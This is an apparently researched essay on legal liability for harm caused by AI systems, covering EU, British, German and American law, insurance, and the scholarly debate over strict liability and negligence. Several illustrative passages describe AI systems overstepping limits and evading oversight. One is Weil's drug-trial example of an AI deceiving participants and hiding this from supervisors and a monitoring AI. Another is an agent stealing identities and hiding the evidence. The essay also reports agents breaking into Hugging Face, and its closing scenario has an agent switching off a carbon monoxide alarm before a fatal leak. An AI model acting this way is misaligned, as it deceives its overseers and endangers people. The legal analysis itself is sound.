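Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

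Article 10 tells courts to presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

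Suppose an app that recommends insulin doses tells a man to take ten times his usual amount, and he dies. His family shows the court the recommendation and his medical records, and the court orders the company to produce its test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. If it hands over results that nobody can interpret, the family can argue that an error this large makes a defect likely. The company might answer that he entered the wrong weight, but it would have to prove it.

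A company can still avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes this defence. It cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect came from a later software update that it controlled. The new directive also ends the caps that the old one allowed on liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. Germany had set its cap at €85 million.

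Each EU country needs its own statute to carry out the directive, and Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, a family cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The family might also be able to sue the state for its delay. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so a death in 2027 involving software released in 2025 falls under the old law. Lawyers will no doubt argue about when an update creates a new product.

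The directive does not cover people who use AI carelessly, such as a hospital that ignores a system's warnings. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups had argued that the EU already had enough rules, while supporters feared 27 different national approaches to proof.

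The European Parliament had wanted something much stronger. In 2020 it proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a cap of €2 million for a death. Germany's 1909 law on cars combined strict liability with a cap in essentially the same way, but Germany did not require insurance until 1939.

### Self-driving vehicles, and other AI in Britain

Britain settled who pays for self-driving accidents before it had any self-driving cars on sale. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for any death or injury. Claimants do not need to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. For the purposes of the Fatal Accidents Act, the 2018 Act treats the death as caused by the insurer's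 "wrongful act, neglect or default", so wording that dates from 1846 now covers accidents in which nobody did anything wrong.

The victim's own carelessness still reduces the damages, and the insurer can refuse to pay a policyholder who tampered with the software or knowingly failed to install a critical update. The word "caused" may also be hard to apply. If a child runs in front of a car that brakes perfectly and still hits her, a court will have to decide whether the car or the child caused the accident, which is close to deciding who was at fault.

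The rule applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up the approval system, makes a company answerable for how each approved vehicle drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

Germany extended its existing motor vehicle law to self-driving cars. The keeper is strictly liable, and the cap for deaths and injuries in one accident is €10 million, twice the limit for ordinary driving.

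American families usually have to prove negligence or a defect to win compensation. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jurors valued the losses at $129 million and assigned Tesla a third of the blame, or about $43 million, then added $200 million in punitive damages. California requires companies that test or run driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in judgments, about a fiftieth of the award against Tesla.

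For other AI, British claimants rely on negligence or the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which does not clearly treat software as a product. The Law Commission warned in a July 2025 discussion paper that nobody might be liable for some harms caused by autonomous systems. It has since taken on a review of product liability, but its recommendations do not change the law until Parliament acts.

### American statutes and bills

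California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system acted autonomously. If a shop's AI agent sends a customer dangerous instructions, the shop cannot defend itself by saying that the agent did so unprompted. It can still argue that the instructions did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was to blame. The statute creates no new claim and does not introduce strict liability.

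Another Californian law, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Someone injured by a breach can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater.

Two proposals in Congress would go further. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, the same month Hawley's subcommittee heard Garcia testify. It would define AI systems as products, settling the dispute over whether they are products or services, and let individuals sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. States could keep stricter rules. The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

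Others want Congress to stop the states from legislating. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the wrongful-death laws that families rely on are not AI laws. The order therefore probably has little effect on their suits, but a broadly worded Act of Congress could have much more.

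### Suits by the states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general did the same on 14 October. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The complaints cite suicides, violence and dangerous medical advice, but the states are the plaintiffs. Penalties in such cases generally go to the public treasury, as deodands were supposed to go to the Crown, and a bereaved family must bring its own claim.

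The states also complain about AI agents that act against their users' intentions, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tested them. California followed on 16 November with a suit over a July attack in which OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

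Nobody died, but the case raises the question of liability to strangers, which most of the chatbot suits do not. Hugging Face was not a customer and had not agreed to any terms of use. A victim in that position can sue for negligence, and the SAFE AI Act draft appears to be written with such victims in mind.

### What insurers cover

Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays if the business injures someone. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI, for use from January 2026. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury, so a firm with that clause might have no cover if its chatbot contributed to a death. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

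Specialist AI insurance exists, but much of it covers poor performance. One policy, which the Canadian firm Armilla launched with Lloyd's insurers in 2025, pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policyholder might have a claim if a chatbot's accuracy dropped from 95 to 85 per cent, but might not if the chatbot had always given the same dangerous answer.

Large developers have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Split equally among the 33 coordinated suits, $300 million would be about $9 million each, and one verdict the size of Tesla's would use four fifths of it. OpenAI had also discussed setting aside investors' money for claims.

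Motorists in Britain and every EU country must carry insurance that covers deaths they cause. None of the laws described here requires the developer of a chatbot or an AI agent to do the same, so a family that wins a case against a small developer may find that the company has little money left to pay them. Character.AI's claimants could face this problem.

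## The case for writing AI liability rules early, and the case for waiting

Legislatures can tell AI companies in advance what a future accident will cost them, but judges cannot, because they make law only when someone brings them a case. The American legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes this point in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research. (Tort law is the part of civil law that lets injured people sue.) He argues that companies act on the liability they expect, and that the first lawsuits over a very dangerous system may come too late to change how anyone builds it.

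### Strict liability before the first catastrophe

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects negligence law to set too low a standard for AI companies. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether he was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether he could have taken a lighter car. Weil thinks courts would likewise ask whether a developer had used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable system reliably safe, so a developer could follow every accepted practice and still release something dangerous. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm anyway, which gives it a reason to look for better precautions.

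That incentive weakens once the damages exceed what the company can pay. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes to charge for the risk earlier, through lawsuits over smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into joining. It hides this from its human supervisors and a second AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

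The sum depends almost entirely on the 0.2 per cent estimate. At 0.02 per cent each participant would get $2 million, and nobody has a reliable way to tell the two risks apart. Weil admits the difficulty but answers that any safety regulator has to make the same estimate, and has to make it before there is a failure to learn from. That is fair, though a regulator would not give the money to 100 people as a windfall. Like the Massachusetts railroad fine of 1840, the payment depends on the company's conduct rather than the victim's loss. American law would also have to drop the rule that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, a change Weil thinks is more likely to come through legislation.

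He concedes that the scheme has a larger limit, since it gives developers little to fear if they don't expect small accidents to come before a catastrophe. He would therefore also require insurance, with more cover for systems that have more dangerous abilities. A company could not release a system unless it could buy an affordable policy or raise the money from investors instead.

Britain made motorists insure from 1931, when insurers already sold motor policies and had years of claims to price them from. Insurers have no such record for a trillion-dollar AI accident, and some are excluding AI from ordinary policies. A compulsory insurance law passed now might in effect ban whatever insurers could not price. Insurance is also unlikely to work without liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) warned California's advisers in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. If an insurer's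 customers cannot lose a lawsuit, it has no claims to pay and no reason to demand precautions.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a nonprofit group's model bill for American states, the most developed recent proposal for strict liability. Developers of the largest general-purpose models would be strictly liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or major disruption to critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. Anyone who released a model's weights, the numbers that let others run it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The summary mentions no duty to insure, so victims' families would depend on what the developer could pay. If a model caused 99 deaths and met none of the other thresholds, the families would have only the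 ordinary law.

An early statute can also protect companies. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, with almost the same threshold: 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The bill would limit lawsuits over harm on that scale if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI backed this protection before anyone had brought a claim of that size, whereas English railways asked Parliament for a cap in 1863, after seventeen years of paying claims under Lord Campbell's Act.

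### Waiting for settled norms

Frazier (2025), in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, accepts that lawsuits such as Megan Garcia's against Character.AI are warranted. But he thinks it may be premature to rely on them to govern the industry, because safety practices are still changing and judges without technical training could shape AI in ways nobody intended. He also distrusts state legislatures, which were considering most of the more than 1,000 AI bills pending in mid-2025. A company selling one product nationwide might have to satisfy dozens of different standards, and large developers can pay for the legal work more easily than small ones. Frazier wants Congress to prevent this patchwork of state laws.

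Weil answers that strict liability avoids the patchwork because it has no compliance rules that could differ between states. But damages would still differ, because death statutes vary between states. Florida compensates parents for grief and New York does not, so the same strict rule would cost a company very different sums in the two states.

His reply about unsettled norms is better. Legislators who disagree about how dangerous AI is will struggle to agree on safety rules, but they can adopt a liability rule without settling that question. If the optimists are right, companies will pay little. Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill on these lines, which Frazier criticises. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it steals strangers' identities and hides the evidence. Under existing law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that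 the developer had neglected. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a civil wrong, and if neither the user nor any firm that had adapted the model intended it or could have foreseen it.

Anyone who waits for the courts also assumes that they will reach a decision. Garcia's case settled before the court decided it, and Congress has not passed a uniform rule either.

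Dean Ball, a policy researcher, worries instead that the courts may act too boldly. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, a February 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, he describes how American judges and scholars made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products in the mid-twentieth century, almost without legislation. They expected companies to compete on safety and insurers to spread the cost. Ball calls the result a failure. Malpractice premiums rose by 30 per cent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, many vaccine makers closed or left the American market, and some towns could no longer get insurance.

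The courts partly corrected themselves. Gifford finds that from the 1980s most returned to something like negligence for faults in a product's design or warnings, and Ball added a correction on this point to his essay. That change took about two decades, whereas New York's legislature has kept its pecuniary-loss rule for 179 years. Judge-made rules can also last a long time, as the English fellow-servant rule did until 1948.

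In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball concludes that tort law in all likelihood already applies to AI. He does not recommend delay, and considers defending the status quo the riskiest course for developers, since a judge could impose strict liability at any time. One of his alternatives is for AI systems to negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developer and customer and set terms for compensating third parties. Prussian railways show the danger of relying on contracts, because the companies soon used their terms to exclude their own liability and legislators later had to forbid the practice.

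By April, Ball (2025) had a fuller plan, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It proposes that private bodies under government supervision certify developers who volunteer. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which a ChatGPT user carried out, might have no claim if the company had been certified.

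### Legislating on proof, disclosure and insurance

A legislature could also leave the fault standard to judges and write rules only on evidence and insurance. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, defends negligence as the main test for general-purpose models because it is flexible and takes account of an activity's benefits to other people. In Lawfare, he and two co-authors proposed using tort law, preferably with some legislative changes, until regulation arrives.

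The opacity of AI systems may be less of an obstacle to liability than it seems. Abraham and Sharkey point out in *Untangling AI Liability* that a court can decide whether a company behaved reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without knowing what happened inside the model. They expect negligence to suit some uses of AI and strict liability or special legislation to suit others.

Plaintiffs still need the company's records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues for documenting safety work and notes that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, so even voluntary standards may matter in court. With the developer's records, a family could show a jury how its test results compare with such a standard. The new EU rules already let courts order disclosure, though in support of strict product liability. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires disclosure without adding liability.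 It makes large developers report their risks and safeguards but limits the financial penalties to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025).

The British Road Traffic Act of 1930 is the clearest precedent for this course, because Parliament required insurance but left the judges' definition of negligence unchanged. The Act has the same weakness, since a victim who cannot prove fault gets nothing, as Clifford Snelling's family found in 1975.

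Rules on proof can reduce that problem, but they also change the fault standard in practice. If a court presumes carelessness and only the company has the evidence to disprove it, the rule comes close to strict liability. A Prussian ministry suggested such a presumption for railways in the 1830s as the milder option. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, opposes any special rules, arguing that general law is enough and that heavier penalties for using AI would favour well-funded firms over start-ups and charities.

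### Steamboats and red flags

The American law review article quoted earlier on Britain's red flag laws draws lessons for AI from those laws and from three steamboat laws. It criticizes California's Senate Bill 1047, a broad AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. Congress passed an inspection law that July, but did not define a safe boiler or say how many lifeboats were "suitable". Local judges, who knew little about steamboats, chose the inspectors. In July 1852 at least 70 people died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay*, which carried two lifeboats for about 500 passengers. Thirty-three days later Congress required pressure tests for boilers and licences for pilots and engineers, but enforcement remained local. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, whose boiler had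 been badly repaired, blew up near Memphis and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871.

The article concludes that AI laws need technical detail, central expertise and rules on use as well as design. It also warns that detailed rules can become outdated, citing the red flag laws, which set precise limits for traction engines that made no sense for cars. SB 1047 had a similar fault. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train, but by early 2025 Anthropic had reportedly trained a model with just under 10²⁶ calculations for a few tens of millions of dollars. Falling training costs would soon have exempted models that legislators meant to cover. The Future of Life Institute's bill keeps the 10²⁶ figure but has no cost test.

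Neither history is much evidence about timing. Congress legislated 31 years after Robert Fulton's steamboat succeeded on the Hudson in 1807, and still wrote a poor law. These were also mainly safety laws, not liability laws. "Suitable" is a bad instruction for an inspector, but negligence law depends on an equally vague word, "reasonable", which a jury applies after the accident, once it has heard the facts. The 1838 Act did contain one liability rule, in section 13, which Congress could write without knowing how to build a safe boiler. If a boiler burst, courts were to presume the owner negligent unless he proved otherwise.

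### Gifford's forecast for self-driving cars

In 2018 Gifford used his four factors to predict the law for self-driving cars. He expected injuries to fall by 90 per cent or more if everyone used the cars, but individual claims to become harder to prove. A victim might have to work out what happened from the signals of two vehicles and the road's equipment, and from the actions of a driver who should have taken over. He therefore thought a scheme like workers' compensation was likely. Manufacturers and road operators would pay into a common fund, and an agency would pay victims limited sums regardless of who caused the crash. Only Congress could make this work nationally, and he expected fierce opposition from injury lawyers.

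Gifford relied on forecasts that such cars would be widely available to consumers by 2021. By November 2026 the main American service, Waymo, was selling rides rather than cars, at more than half a million rides a week. His safety forecast has been more accurate. In the company's own analysis of its driving through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

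Congress has not created the compensation scheme, and the safety record may be one reason. Frequent injuries and the threat of full jury awards had pushed American employers to accept workers' compensation, and safer cars reduce both pressures. Proof is easier with Waymo than Gifford feared, because one company develops the driving system, runs the cars and holds their data. An injured pedestrian can sue a single solvent company, much as a railway passenger could. Proof may still be difficult when private owners buy cars that use several companies' equipment.

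As recently as March 2026, Logue proposed in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that Congress set up fixed payments for all physical injuries from AI, including those caused by medical systems and robots, in place of state lawsuits. He would exclude financial advice because a market crash hits everyone at once, so insurers cannot spread the loss.

### How far AI harms resemble railway deaths

Railway deaths were frequent, visible and easy to count, and families could usually trace them to one company that could pay. Deaths linked to chatbots lack some of these features. Unlike the wrecked wagons at Sonning Cutting, which anyone could see, a chatbot conversation stays private until a relative finds it or the company produces it.

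Counting the deaths a chatbot causes is harder still, because some users would have died anyway. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, and people like them die by suicide at a rate of 10 in 100,000 a year. About 1,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it caused another 20 deaths, the total would rise by 2 per cent. That is less than the normal variation from one year to the next, so the extra deaths could go unnoticed, as 20 railway deaths could not.

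The family at least knows which company ran the chatbot, though Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that the company may be unable to pay. Causation would still be the hardest thing to prove, so access to the conversations would probably help families more than a stricter fault rule.

The victim of an AI agent may not know whom to sue. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were easy to trace to a defendant because they belonged to one large company. A person who loses savings to an agent that hides who runs it is more like the victim of a hit-and-run driver. Britain eventually compensated hit-and-run victims through a fund that all motor insurers paid into, and a stricter fault rule would not have helped them.

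No railway accident caused a loss comparable to $1 trillion. Parliament, juries and insurers could learn from each crash before the next, and railway companies could pay passengers' claims out of a small part of their receipts. OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance for AI risks would cover 0.03 per cent of a $1 trillion loss.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the liability of American nuclear operators, made them insure up to the limit, and left the public to bear any losses above it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop for AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict but limited liability for developers in a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Weil objects that developers should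 bear the risk of the worst outcomes because nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe through regulation.

His objection depends on how high the limit is. A developer worth $200 billion cannot lose more than that, so a $200 billion limit would hardly weaken its incentives, but a $1 billion limit would weaken them a great deal.

### One death under three old laws

Suppose a small property company uses an AI agent to run the heating and alarms in a block of flats. A carbon monoxide alarm keeps interrupting the agent's maintenance work, so the agent switches it off. A boiler then leaks carbon monoxide and kills a tenant. Her husband and children lose £600,000 in income and care. The company has £100,000 and already owes other people £400,000.

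Under the 1846 design, the family must prove that a person was careless. The agent is not an employee, so the company is not vicariously liable for its mistake, but a jury might blame the manager who let it control the alarms. The family would then win £600,000, with nothing for grief. The company would owe £1 million in total and have only £100,000 to pay it, so the family would collect a tenth of its award, or £60,000.

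The 1909 German design would make the agent's keeper pay without proof of carelessness. The keeper is probably the property company, because it uses the agent for its own purposes, though lawyers could argue that the developer has more control. The company could hardly call its own agent's decision an unavoidable outside event. If the cap were £400,000, the company would owe £800,000 in all, and the family would collect £50,000. If the developer counted as the keeper and could pay, the family would receive the full £400,000.

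Under the 1930 British design, the family must again prove carelessness, but an insurer pays the whole £600,000. Under the original Act, the insurer might refuse to pay if the company had broken a condition of the policy, perhaps by failing to install an update.

The table assumes that the property company is the keeper and that the insurer has no such excuse. A family that proves carelessness can claim more than the cap, as in Germany.

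| Design | Who pays | Family can prove carelessness | Family cannot prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1846 | Property company | £60,000 | Nothing |
| 1909 | Property company | £60,000 | £50,000 |
| 1930 | Insurer | £600,000 | Nothing |
| 1909 liability with 1930 insurance | Insurer | £600,000 | £400,000 |

The last row is best for the family, and is close to what the European Parliament proposed for high-risk AI in 2020. It also costs the most in premiums, which an insurer would have to set using few past claims. An insurer could manage the loss from one death, but if the same software error switched off alarms in 10,000 buildings on one night and a tenant died in each, claims at £400,000 a death would total £4 billion. The 1909 Act also capped the total for each accident. If a court treated the whole night as one accident and that cap were £10 million, each family that could not prove carelessness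 would receive £1,000.
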